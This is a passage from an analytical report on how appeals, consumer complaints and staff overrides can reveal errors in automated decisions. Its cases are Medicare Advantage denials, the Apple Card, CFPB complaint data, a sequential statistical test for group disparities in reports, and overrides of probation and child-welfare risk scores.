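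New documents submitted on appeal also don't prove that the original denial was right. One insurer denied a CT scan to a patient with endometrial cancer, then reversed the denial five weeks later after the doctor appealed and sent more information. This appears to be the kind of case AHIP describes, but doctors working for the Inspector General reviewed the file and concluded that the original request had contained enough information to justify the scan.

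If only half of the skilled nursing reversals corrected errors, the range would shift from 17–99% to 9–91%. The upper figure is also unreliable, because an insurer can uphold its own mistake. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher whom Connole interviewed, would require insurers to give a reason for each reversal, which would separate bad decisions from billing-code errors and from patients whose condition had changed.

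### A random sample of denials from 2019

The CT scan case comes from an earlier study that did not rely on appeals. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used a random sample of the prior authorisation denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Medicare coverage experts reviewed 247 denials from the sample, and doctors reviewed the cases that depended on medical need. HHS OIG estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 9% to 19%).

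The investigators accepted a denial if the first doctor considered the care unnecessary, but counted it as wrong only if three doctors agreed that the care was necessary. The 13% may therefore be somewhat low. The reviewers also relied on records that the insurers supplied.

It is tempting to set this 13% against the 95% from June 2024, or to subtract it from the 17%, but several things changed between the two studies:

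- **The year.** From 2024, a new federal rule barred Medicare Advantage insurers from applying stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare. In 2019 the guidance was vague enough that investigators couldn't tell whether some of the denials broke the rules.
- **The service.** The 2019 sample covered every kind of care that needed prior authorisation. Scans were the most common service among the wrong denials. The 2024 figures cover only admission to skilled nursing facilities.
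- **The standard.** In the 2019 study, outside experts compared each request with Medicare's rules. In 2024 the insurers reconsidered their own decisions, perhaps with new documents in front of them.

The percentages also have different denominators. The 13% is a share of all denials, while the 95% is a share of the appealed ones.

A fairer comparison uses appeals from the same year as the sample. KFF reports that in 2019 patients appealed 7.5% of prior authorisation denials across all services, and insurers reversed just over 80% of the denials appealed. The formula then gives a range of about 6% to 98%. The random review put the true figure at about 13%, near the bottom of that range. Assuming that unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones would have overstated the error rate by a factor of about six.

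The appealed cases were therefore far from typical. Patients and doctors seem to appeal the denials they have a good chance of overturning, so the reversal rate is a poor guide to denials that nobody appealed.

Counting only reversals as errors misses most of the wrong denials. The 2022 study estimated that the 15 insurers wrongly denied 1,631 requests in that week and reversed 343 of those denials within three months, leaving nearly four-fifths in place. In the sample, insurers reversed every wrong denial that anyone appealed, so the main obstacle was getting people to appeal.

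In this setting, the reporting probability is the chance that someone appeals a wrong denial. Most of the 343 reversals followed an appeal, so that probability was likely a little under 21%. This is well above the 7.5% appeal rate for denials in general, further evidence that people tend to appeal the right cases. But the estimate depends on a small number of cases. Wrong denials that insurers later reversed made up 2.8% of all denials in the study, with an interval of 1.4% to 5.7%.

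The 2.8% also allows a rough test of the premise that reversals mark errors. If patients appealed 7.5% of denials and insurers reversed about 80% of those, then insurers reversed about 6% of all denials. Fewer than half of the reversed denials would then have been wrong by the reviewers' standard. Given the interval around the 2.8%, that share could be anything from a quarter to nearly all. The estimate may also be too low, because the 2.8% excludes reversals made after three months.

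Some of the people hurt most by wrong denials may not appeal. Yaver points out that older people with cognitive decline are poorly equipped to fight an insurer, and that relatives may have to do it during a family crisis. Even a successful appeal delays care. In the 2024 data, insurers took six days on average to decide a skilled nursing appeal, and ten days or more in 17% of cases, according to LeadingAge. Many of those patients would have waited in a hospital bed.

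### Appeal rates from 0.2% to 18%

The lawsuit's 0.2% appeal rate seems to contradict the official rates of 7.5%, 11.5% and 18%. It most likely covers a different kind of denial. Insurers refuse far more bills for care patients have already received than requests for future care, and people rarely appeal refused bills.

The 2022 study includes figures for 2018 that show the difference:

| | Denials in 2018 | Reversed after an appeal | Reversals as a share of denials | Implied appeal rate |
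|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | 1.5 million | 86,193 | 5.7% | about 8% |
| Payment | 56.2 million | 258,524 | 0.5% | about 0.6% |

The last column assumes that insurers reversed 75% of appeals of both kinds, which is roughly what the Inspector General found for 2014 to 2016. On that assumption, patients and providers appealed prior authorisation denials more than ten times as often as payment denials. Providers under contract with an insurer can also dispute unpaid bills through a separate process, which keeps many disagreements out of the appeal counts.

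The 0.2% figure is not far from the appeal rate for unpaid bills but is much too low for prior authorisation. Neither rate is quite right for the lawsuit, which concerns patients whose insurer stopped paying during a stay. The Inspector General's 18% covers only admissions, and KFF's figures combine all services.

Appeal rates also vary a lot between insurers. KFF found that in 2024 patients appealed 1.6% of prior authorisation denials at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser reversed 51% of its appealed denials, which establishes an error rate of at least 0.8% across all its denials but doesn't show how many of the 98.4% that patients didn't appeal were also wrong.

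Nobody can calculate the bounds for 2025, because a new federal rule made insurers publish the percentage of appeals in which they reversed a denial, but not how many appeals they received. KFF's figure of 67% for 2025 isn't comparable with the 80.7% for 2024. It covers only non-urgent requests at the six largest insurers, and KFF weighted it by the number of members rather than the number of appeals.

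The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, is testing the collection of more detailed data by plan and type of service, and expects to require it from all plans in 2027. The Inspector General also plans to examine a sample of case files on care after hospital stays, according to LeadingAge. If investigators draw that sample at random and include denials that nobody appealed, a few hundred files could narrow the range from 17%–99% to about ten percentage points, as 247 files did for 2019. They could also combine the review with appeal records to estimate how many errors never led to an appeal. To learn anything about nH Predict, they would need to include decisions to end a stay and find out which of those patients' reviews the program had helped schedule.

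## Complaints about lending: the Apple Card and a test on mortgage data

An appeal normally reopens one decision, but a complaint can lead a regulator to examine all of a lender's decisions, including those nobody complained about. This happened with the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple and Goldman Sachs launched in August 2019. Goldman Sachs decided who got a card and how much each person could borrow.

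On November 7, 2019, a tech entrepreneur began complaining on Twitter that Goldman Sachs had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed sex discrimination and criticised the bank's reliance on algorithms that a customer service agent couldn't explain. One of Apple's co-founders tweeted that he too had received much better terms than his wife. Within days Goldman Sachs raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. Like an insurer's reversal on appeal, the increases don't show that the first decisions were wrong, since the bank had an obvious interest in ending the publicity.

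### Nearly 400,000 applications

The New York State Department of Financial Services, which enforces fair lending laws in the state, opened an investigation. Its analysts examined the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the card's launch and the first complaints (*Report on Apple Card Investigation*, 2021). The data included people who had never complained, and the publicity could not have affected who applied.

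US law recognises two kinds of discrimination in lending. Disparate treatment is the deliberate use of a forbidden characteristic, such as sex. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that doesn't mention sex still produces unequal results. The Department found evidence of neither. It tested for disparate impact with regression, which estimates the difference in outcomes between women and men while holding other measured characteristics constant. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

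The Department also asked Goldman Sachs to explain its decision on each person who had complained of discrimination. In every case the bank identified lawful factors such as credit score, debt, income or missed payments. Many couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms, but the spouses usually had different credit scores. Sometimes only one spouse was named on the mortgage, so only that spouse had built a record of paying it.

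The complaints did expose other problems. Goldman Sachs had made customers wait six months to appeal their credit limits, a rule it dropped within days of the tweets. Federal law requires lenders to explain a refusal but not a low limit, so customers could not find out why theirs was low. The Department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, and Apple's website now describes the data used in the decisions.

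The regression could not test whether the credit characteristics themselves were fair. Suppose a bank gives everyone with a high credit score a $10,000 limit and everyone else $4,000. If 60% of men and 40% of women have high scores, the average limit is $7,600 for men and $6,400 for women, but a regression that holds the score constant will show no difference between them.

To judge the score, an analyst would need to know whether women repaid as often as men with the same score. If women repaid more often, the score would underrate them, and a bank that treated equal scores equally would still lend them too little. The Department's report doesn't describe such a comparison. It also omits the regression's estimates, so readers can't tell how close the "similar" outcomes were.

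The New York State Department of Financial Services acknowledged that lawful credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination. It gave the example of payday loans, which are small, expensive, short-term loans that New York prohibits. Payday lenders typically don't tell credit reporting agencies when a borrower repays, but unpaid loans often appear on credit reports. Defaulting can therefore lower a borrower's credit score, while repaying usually doesn't raise it.

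The most famous complaint about the Apple Card was a poor guide to what regulators eventually penalised. In October 2024 a federal regulator ordered Apple and Goldman Sachs to pay $89 million, alleging that they had mishandled disputed transactions and misled customers about interest-free payment plans (Fortune's *Apple and Goldman Sachs fined $89 million over Apple Card missteps* (2024)). The companies had launched the card despite warnings that the system for handling disputes wasn't ready. The failures affected hundreds of thousands of users, according to *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*.

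### Who complains

The people who complained to New York about the Apple Card had generally had no trouble getting credit before. Almost all complained because, after that experience, a refusal or poor terms surprised them. Someone used to being turned down would have been less surprised and so perhaps less likely to complain. The entrepreneur's wife could also compare her limit with her husband's. A single woman with the same limit might have had no reason to suspect anything.

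Complaint rates also vary widely by state. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that penalised Apple and Goldman Sachs, takes complaints about financial companies from the whole country. In 2025 it received the most complaints per resident from Georgia and the fewest from Vermont, among the states. The table combines counts from the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) with the 2020 census.

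| Complaints per 100,000 residents, 2025 | Georgia | Vermont | Georgia as a multiple of Vermont |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit reporting | 4,319 | 150 | 29 |
| Debt collection | 287 | 16 | 18 |
| Credit cards | 45 | 15 | 3 |
| Mortgages | 16 | 6 | 2.6 |
| All products | 4,833 | 217 | 22 |

Some of this gap may be real, for example because Georgians may have more debts in collection. But the same three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, compile most credit reports in both states, and they are very unlikely to make 29 times as many mistakes about Georgians. The gap in credit card complaints is only threefold. Most of the gap in credit reporting complaints probably comes from differences in how readily people complain, or how often somebody else complains for them.

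News coverage can change complaint rates too. Complaints about checking accounts jumped in early 2025 after the CFPB announced several enforcement cases, although the cases concerned past conduct.

### 6.6 million complaints in a year

The CFPB received 6,635,400 complaints in 2025, compared with 352,400 in 2019. It forwards most of them to the companies, which normally have 15 days to reply. Credit reporting accounted for 88% of the 2025 total, followed by debt collection (387,400 complaints), credit cards (114,100) and checking or savings accounts (104,200). Between 2019 and 2025, credit reporting complaints grew by a factor of about 37, while all other complaints grew by a factor of about four.

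The count doesn't measure how many people had a problem. Since 2017, consumers have been able to name up to four companies on one form, and the CFPB counts a complaint against each. So one wrong entry on a credit report can become four complaints, against the three agencies and the company that supplied the information. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) also attributes the growth in complaints to social media personalities who give credit advice and to credit repair companies, which charge to help remove bad entries from credit reports.

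The CFPB also blames AI. It says that language models and AI agents "empower bad actors to flood the system" with duplicate and baseless complaints, but it doesn't estimate how many complaints people write with AI. In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints, or 8% of those the CFPB forwarded, because they suspected fraud. But one credit reporting agency made more than 90% of these returns. It probably labels complaints as suspected fraud much more freely than its competitors do, so 8% is not a reliable estimate of the share of complaints that are false.

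A complaint drafted with ChatGPT may still be true. According to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), credit reporting agencies use software that rejects batches of complaints with the same phrases and sentences, and the CFPB has acknowledged that this is a problem when consumers use AI to write them. Two people with errors on their credit reports could easily get similar text from the same chatbot. The agencies also reuse text in their replies, some of which the CFPB found in identical or nearly identical form more than 1,000 times.

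Consumers and companies also disagree about whether the consumer disputed an error before complaining. About 90% of the people who complained about each agency said they had already disputed the error with it. In 2024 and the first half of 2025, Equifax confirmed this in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian confirmed it at least as often as consumers reported it. If an analyst discarded complaints without a confirmed dispute, Experian would look much worse than its competitors, mainly because it confirms more disputes.

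In 2026 the CFPB made it harder to complain about credit reports. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026) reported that by February people had to click through three additional pages before filing a complaint. They must now also state that they raised the error with the credit reporting agency more than 45 days ago or that the dispute is no longer pending, and anyone creating an online account has to verify a mobile phone number. In a July letter (Office of Senator Kim, 2026), Senators Kim and Elizabeth Warren argued that no law requires consumers to go to the credit reporting agency first, and pointed out that the CFPB had announced the changes without presenting evidence of abuse.

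The CFPB had already answered such criticism in June, when it said that some people use complaints to get around the dispute process Congress created. It also said that until it fixes these problems, it can't rely on the complaint data to reflect market conditions or consumers' experiences. Whoever is right, a fall in complaints during 2026 would not show that credit reports had become more accurate, because the probability that consumers report a problem has changed.

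These complaints are also poor evidence about AI. Consumers choose a product and an issue, such as "incorrect information on your report", which describes the problem but not how the company caused it. An applicant rejected by an algorithm would choose the same category as one rejected by a loan officer, and applicants may not know which made the decision.

The best clues were in the narratives, where consumers describe what happened in their own words. Researchers could search the published narratives for words like "chatbot" or "algorithm". In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing them, saying they were one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). It also dropped its data visualisations, and consumer advocates warned that patterns of misconduct would become harder to see (Law360, *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint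 Database*). In September, Jacobs (2026) noted in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers* that narratives had contributed to several ProPublica investigations. The CFPB can still read the narratives, but outsiders can no longer use them to look for problems with AI.

### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of users

The Apple Card investigation relied on data that only the bank could supply. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) examines what an outsider could learn about discrimination from reports alone. Its method checks whether a group makes up a larger share of the reports than of the people who use the system.

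A group can be overrepresented in reports because the system harms its members more often or because they report more readily. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio as the number of reports divided by the number of harmful events. If 2,000 people suffer harm and the database receives 1,000 reports, the ratio is 0.5. False reports also count, so the ratio differs from the reporting probability and could exceed one if there were enough of them.

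Let ρ be this ratio for the whole population and ρ_G the ratio for group G. The relative risk of the group is its harm rate divided by the average harm rate. The derivation has four steps:

1. By definition, the group's reports per person equal ρ_G times its harm rate, and the population's reports per person equal ρ times the average harm rate.
2. Dividing the first by the second, the group's reporting rate relative to the average is (ρ_G/ρ) × relative risk.
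3. By Bayes' rule, that relative reporting rate is also the group's share of reports divided by its share of the population. Suppose the test has established that this is at least β.
4. Then (ρ_G/ρ) × relative risk ≥ β. If the group's ratio is at most b times the average, so that ρ_G/ρ ≤ b, it follows that:

**relative risk ≥ β / b**

For example, suppose a group makes up 10% of 100,000 loan applicants but files 17.5% of 1,000 reports, so it is overrepresented by a factor of 1.75. If its members file at most 1.25 times as many reports per harmful event as the average applicant, their relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, which means they suffer harm at least 40% more often than the average applicant.

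The bound is the same whether one in a hundred harmed people reports or half of them do, provided the group isn't much more inclined to report than everyone else. The method therefore works even when underreporting makes a harm rate impossible to calculate. But it finds only differences between groups, so a lender that wrongly refused half of every group would pass the test.

### Why the test can run after every report

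Reports arrive one at a time, and an administrator would like to raise the alarm as soon as possible. But repeating an ordinary significance test after every report is unreliable, because each test has some chance of a false alarm, and a false alarm becomes almost certain if reports keep coming.

One solution that Dai and colleagues use is a form of betting. For the group with 10% of the applicants and a β of 2, the test is whether the group accounts for more than 20% of reports. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets before each report that it will come from this group. The odds are four to one, which is fair if the group's share is exactly 20%. If the gambler stakes a fifth of the money each time, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.8 and any other report multiplies it by 0.8.

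At a share of 20%, the expected multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. At a lower share, the gambler loses on average. In both cases, by a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance of *ever* turning $1 into $K is at most 1/K. If the gambler becomes rich, the share is very probably above 20%. Checking the gambler's total after every report does no harm, because the 1/K limit holds however often someone checks.

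The researchers run a separate bet for each group. With 29 groups, they set K at 29/0.1, or $290, to limit the chance of wrongly flagging any group to 10%. If a group's true share of reports is 40%, the gambler would typically reach $290 after about 56 reports. The actual test also adjusts the stake over time, using only earlier reports.

Their second method simply counts the reports from each group and compares the count with a threshold. For t reports, a population share of μ, N groups and an error limit of α, the threshold is:

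**t × β × μ + C × √(2.07 × t × ln(N × (2 + log₂ t)² / α))**

The first term is the number of reports expected from the group if its share of reports were exactly β times its population share. The second is a safety margin that allows for chance, repeated testing and the number of groups. In the strict version, C is ½, the largest possible standard deviation of a yes-or-no event. In the example, this version would raise an alarm only if at least 43 of the first 100 reports came from the group, compared with about 28 for a one-off 5% test of a single group. The approximate version uses the standard deviation at the threshold share, which is smaller and gives earlier alarms, but its guarantee holds only for large numbers of reports.

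These guarantees concern a group's share of the reports, not whether the reports are true. They also assume that each report is drawn independently from the same distribution. Batches of complaints from one credit repair company would break that assumption. Dai and colleagues say the assumption can be relaxed, but an administrator would still have to recognise the batches.

### Heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination

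For a real stream of reports, the researchers used reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. These came from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, to which patients may report and manufacturers and health professionals must. Later studies established that the vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis most in young men, so the researchers knew the right answer.

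They divided the vaccinated population into 29 groups by age and sex and fed the reports to the tests in the order of arrival. At β = 2, every version flagged men aged 18–29 first:

| Test | Reports before men aged 18–29 were flagged | Date in 2021 | Reports before males aged 12–17 were flagged | Date in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count, approximate | 34 | February 22 | 256 | May 10 |
| Count, strict | 69 | March 28 | 530 | May 30 |
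| Betting | 61 | March 23 | 241 | May 8 |

The tests flagged teenagers later, partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. Even at β = 3, the tests flagged men aged 18–29 after 70 to 111 reports.

The tests might have found the pattern earlier than researchers did, as Dai and colleagues cautiously suggest. But the February date depends on somebody already watching for myocarditis, which doctors had begun to suspect from individual cases in early 2021. Watching for more symptoms would have been practical. With 1,000 symptoms and 29 groups, the gambler in the earlier example would need $290,000 instead of $290, and would typically reach it after about 124 reports instead of 56.

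The original order of the reports also helped. When the researchers shuffled them 100 times, the strict count test flagged a group within 100 reports in only about 20 of the shuffles, compared with about 80 for the betting test and all 100 for the approximate count test.

What a flag at β = 2 means depends on an assumption about false reports. For vaccines, the researchers used a second formula, which gives the harm rate itself rather than the relative risk:

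**harm rate ≥ (β − F) / (T − F)**

T is how often harmed members of the group report, and F is how often unharmed members do, both as multiples of the population's average reporting rate. T must be larger than F. In the researchers' example, β is 1.5, F is 1 and T is 2, so at least half of the group suffered harm. T could be far higher for a rare harm. If T were 50, the same calculation would give a minimum of about 1%.

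The researchers assumed that F was at most 2 in the vaccine case. With β = 2, the formula then gives a lower limit of zero, so a flag indicates only that some members of the group really had myocarditis. The test also doesn't subtract the cases that would have occurred without a vaccine. The researchers considered using those expected rates but judged them too small to matter compared with the uncertainty about reporting.

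### Simulated complaints about mortgages

No comparable stream of reports exists for mortgage refusals, so the researchers simulated one. They used US data on about 183,000 people who applied to three of the largest lenders in 2019. Journalists at The Markup had already found racial disparities in these national data, even among applicants with similar finances. The researchers counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, meaning low debts compared with income. They tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

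The simulation had three versions, and in all of them only people whom a lender had refused could report. In the first, financially healthier people were more likely to report, and the probability fell from 90% for those with healthy ratios to 10% for those with the worst. In the second, everyone reported. In the third, people with the worst ratios were the most likely to report, so most reports did not describe the harm under study. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting test first flagged a group, with that group's true relative risk in brackets.

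| β | Healthier applicants report more | Everyone reports | Less healthy applicants report more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

In every version, the test flagged groups whose risk was truly elevated, even when most reports came from people with poor finances. In that case it flagged groups sooner, but those groups were slightly less badly affected. The test needed 11 to 26 times as many reports with β at 1.8 as with β at 1.2. The researchers advise starting with a low β, since retesting the same reports at a higher β is statistically valid.

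The strict count test needed several times as many reports, and in one version at β = 1.8 it never raised an alarm within 40,000 reports. The approximate test was fastest but less reliable. In one case the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05, though this may be a typing error, since the neighbouring figures are 1.47 and 1.58.

These results are better than the theorem guarantees. Because the researchers controlled the simulation, they could compare each group's report-to-incidence ratio with the average. The highest ratio was 1.4 times the average in the first version, 2.3 times in the second and 2.7 times in the third. To guarantee a relative risk of 1.2 for any flagged group, β would have to be about 1.7, 2.8 and 3.2 respectively. Of the combinations in the table, only β = 1.8 in the first version meets that standard, and it took over 16,000 reports. In the other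 combinations, the flagged groups had a high risk because of how these particular refusals were distributed, and an administrator without the full data could not have relied on that.

Reporting was also far more common in the simulation than it would be in practice. If only 1% of refused applicants reported, collecting 638 reports would take about 64,000 refusals. More importantly, a lender may be justified in refusing an applicant with a healthy debt-to-income ratio, for instance because the applicant has missed payments. The relative risks in the table are for refusals, and nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid.

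### Shares, a bound on b, and a harm to look for

To use the test, an administrator must know each group's share of the system's users. Mortgage lenders disclose this information, though the CFPB publishes the finalised data about two years late. For the Apple Card, New York had to get the applications from the bank. The reports must also identify the complainant's group. In 2025 only 10% of complaints to the CFPB included the consumer's age, and the agency's annual report doesn't break complaints down by sex or race.

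Smaller groups take longer to flag, even when they are equally overrepresented in reports. In the betting example, a group with 10% of users and 40% of reports takes about 56 reports to flag, while a group with 1% of users and 4% of reports would take over 700.

The bound on b is harder to obtain because analysts can't estimate it from reports alone. Georgians file about 2.5 times their population share of credit reporting complaints. With b = 1.25, an analyst would conclude that Georgians suffer errors at least twice as often as the average American. But if Georgians complain about errors 2.5 times as readily as the average American, they suffer errors no more often.

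Complaints about the Apple Card would have raised the same difficulty. Suppose that half of the applicants were women and that women sent in 80% of the complaints about low limits, which would make them overrepresented by a factor of 1.6. But after a week of news about discrimination against women, they might easily have been four times as likely as men to complain about the same limit, which alone would produce the 80%.

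Someone also has to choose the harm in advance and define it well enough to sort the reports. Unlike "myocarditis after vaccination", "an unfairly low credit limit" isn't a clear category, because neither the applicant nor the administrator knows what limit a fair process would have set.

Dai and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they knew of no public system in mainstream use for collecting and aggregating individual reports about a specific AI system. They imagine a nonprofit collecting reports about one bank's lending algorithm. If the test flagged a group, the nonprofit would gather evidence for a possible discrimination case. That case would still require the bank's records on applicants who never complained.

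## Probation and child-welfare staff who overrode risk scores

Overrides come from the staff who handle a case, while complaints and appeals usually come from the people the decision affects. Agencies can require staff to record every override, so underreporting is less of a problem. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance treated frequent overrides as a sign that a model had limitations, but that inference is safe only if the staff were usually right.

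Courts, probation offices and child-protection agencies have used statistical risk scores for long enough that researchers can compare both the score and the staff decision with what later happened to the person.

### What federal probation officers changed

When someone starts federal supervision in the United States, either on probation or after prison, an officer scores them on 15 factors such as criminal history, employment and drug use. The scoring tool, called the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, turns the total into one of four levels: low, low/moderate, moderate or high. The level guides how closely the officer supervises the person.

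Officers can change the level if a supervisor approves. Court policy allows this for people with sex-offence convictions, persistent violence, severe mental illness, or long criminal records at a young age. For any other reason, the officer must justify the change in writing. Under the policy, overrides should be rare.

In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) studied 259,571 people first assessed between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode the risk level for 27,480 of them (10.6%), raising it in about 99% of cases. Of the low-risk people whose level changed, 47% went straight to high risk.

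The adjusted levels predicted rearrest less accurately than the original ones. They should have predicted it better if the officers had seen dangers that the tool missed. The table measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person whom police rearrested within two years had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person whom they did not, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.5.

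| Reason for override | People | Rearrest rate | AUC, original level | AUC, adjusted level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 13.6% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 23.8% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Two of the four researchers work for the courts' administrative office, and one of them, Lowenkamp, co-wrote the study that described how the tool was built. But most of the studies they review, which cover other tools in Canada and Ohio, also found that overrides reduced accuracy. The drop in Ohio could have been due to chance.

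Officers put 93% of the sex-offence group at the high level, which limits what the fall to 0.51 can show. The measure compares people within the group, so it can't be far above 0.5 when nearly all of them have the same level, even if every one of them was dangerous and belonged at the high level.

A better test is to compare the people whom officers moved to the high level with others at that level. The people officers moved were less risky. Their rearrest rate was 16.9%, below the 18.9% for everyone in the study, while Cohen and colleagues' regression implies a rate of nearly 40% for comparable people whom the tool itself had rated high.

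Closer supervision might have prevented some crimes and so made correct overrides look mistaken. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15% under both the original and the adjusted risk levels. That argument doesn't work, since both figures count the same arrests of the same people. An earlier study they cite is more convincing because it found that people with overrides had about the same rearrest rate as others who started at the same level. Supervision could explain this only if officers had spotted extra risk and then removed almost exactly that amount, so there was probably little extra risk to spot.

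The few downward overrides look better. Officers moved 175 people down to low risk, and police rearrested 17 of them (9.7%), compared with the roughly 36 expected from their original risk levels. Officers may be quite good at recognising people whose risk the tool overestimates, though the sample is small and less supervision may mean that fewer offences are detected.

### Overrides that were not predictions

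Officers made many of the federal overrides because of a policy, not because they thought the tool had misjudged someone. The policy recommended placing people with sex-offence convictions at the highest level while officers investigated their backgrounds, and this group accounts for 45% of all overrides. The courts have since changed the policy, so officers now wait for the background investigation before assigning a level.

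Officers also gave reasons that had more to do with workload than with risk. For instance, they cited electronic location monitoring in 9% of the discretionary overrides for which the researchers could identify a reason. A person on a monitor takes more of an officer's time but is not necessarily more likely to reoffend.

Over half of the reasons for discretionary overrides were factors that the tool already scored, such as drug use and criminal history. Cohen and colleagues call this double-counting, because an officer who raises someone's risk level over a drug problem is using a problem that has already added points to the score. The rearrest figures don't support the view that the tool generally gives drug use too little weight, though an officer could be right about that in a particular case.

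Despite these results, the researchers would not ban overrides. Officers who couldn't change a risk level might instead adjust the answers that produce the score, which would be harder to detect and would make the data less reliable for testing the tool.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016, a screening tool has given them a score from 1 to 20. The score estimates the chance that the authorities will remove a child from the home or that someone will report the family again. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

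After the launch, a technical fault caused database searches to return zeros for some of the information about families. The tool therefore showed some wrong scores, though most were close to the right ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with scores recalculated later from corrected inputs. It covers 11,802 calls in which staff had a real choice.

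Staff departed more often from the wrong scores:

- They investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory label, but only 57% of those that should not have had one.
- Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% when the correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest.
- When the correct score called for a mandatory label, they investigated at about the same rate however low the displayed score was.

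They were less good at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

The correct score here is the one the model should have displayed, which may still misstate the child's risk. Some recalculated scores also differed from those displayed because information about the family had changed since the call. The later version of the paper, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), replaced "erroneous" in the title with "misestimated", which describes the scores better.

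Staff could have overridden wrong scores more often than correct ones without detecting any errors. They could hear the caller and look up the family's records, where the missing information was still available. Someone who ignored the score and relied on those sources would also have departed more often from the wrong scores. Staff did take some notice of the tool, because after its launch they investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score earned a mandatory label, up from 58%. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that learning the job before the tool existed helped staff, so newer staff might do worse.

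The outcomes of the investigations also suggest that staff chose well. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. However, this outcome is known only for families that staff chose to investigate, and the social workers who decide whether to open a case may rely on much the same history that is used to calculate the score.

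A single override was still weak evidence of a wrong label. Staff declined to investigate 34% of all mandatory cases and 43% of the wrongly labelled ones. If 100 of 1,000 labels were wrong, staff would override 340 labels, including 43 wrong ones, so 12.6% of the overridden labels would be wrong, compared with 10% of all labels. Whatever the true share of wrong labels, an overridden label was only about a quarter more likely to be wrong than the average label (43/34 ≈ 1.26).

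### Who was more accurate in Allegheny

In 2022, a second research group, Cheng and colleagues, compared decisions by the county's staff using the tool with those the tool would have made alone. They first found that the tool alone would have been right in 51.0% of cases, and staff using it in 46.5%. The county then supplied corrected data and different rules for which cases to include. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reran the comparison with these changes and put the tool at 48.4% and staff at 50.4%. The researchers concluded that the data did not show which was more accurate.

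The finding on race still held in the corrected data. Following the tool alone would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. The ratio between the two rates also fell, from 1.36 to 1.16, so the smaller gap isn't just a result of fewer investigations. Overrides can therefore change how the burden of investigations is shared between racial groups, even when their effect on accuracy is unclear.

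### One override rate, several explanations

A low override rate may mean the model is good or staff accept whatever it produces, while a high rate may mean the model is bad, a policy requires overrides, or staff fear blame. In each invented example below, staff make 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and override the model in 100 of them by reversing its output.

| Situation | Model's errors | Errors staff corrected | Correct outputs staff reversed | Errors after overrides |
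|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, skilled staff | 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Good model, overrides at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Good model, policy aimed at a low-risk group | 100 | 2 | 98 | 196 |
| Poor model, skilled but hesitant staff | 300 | 90 | 10 | 220 |

At the same 10% override rate, skilled staff cut the good model's errors by more than half, while a badly aimed override policy nearly doubles them. In the last row, the overrides are excellent, but 210 of the model's errors remain because staff intervene too rarely. Cohen and colleagues report that developers of risk tools have suggested limiting overrides to 10% of assessments, or even 2% to 3%. All four examples would meet the 10% limit.

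Overrides reduce the number of errors if more than half of them correct a mistake. But some mistakes matter more than others. If missing a child in danger is nine times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, staff should investigate whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. They could then be right to override low scores even if most of the extra investigations found nothing.

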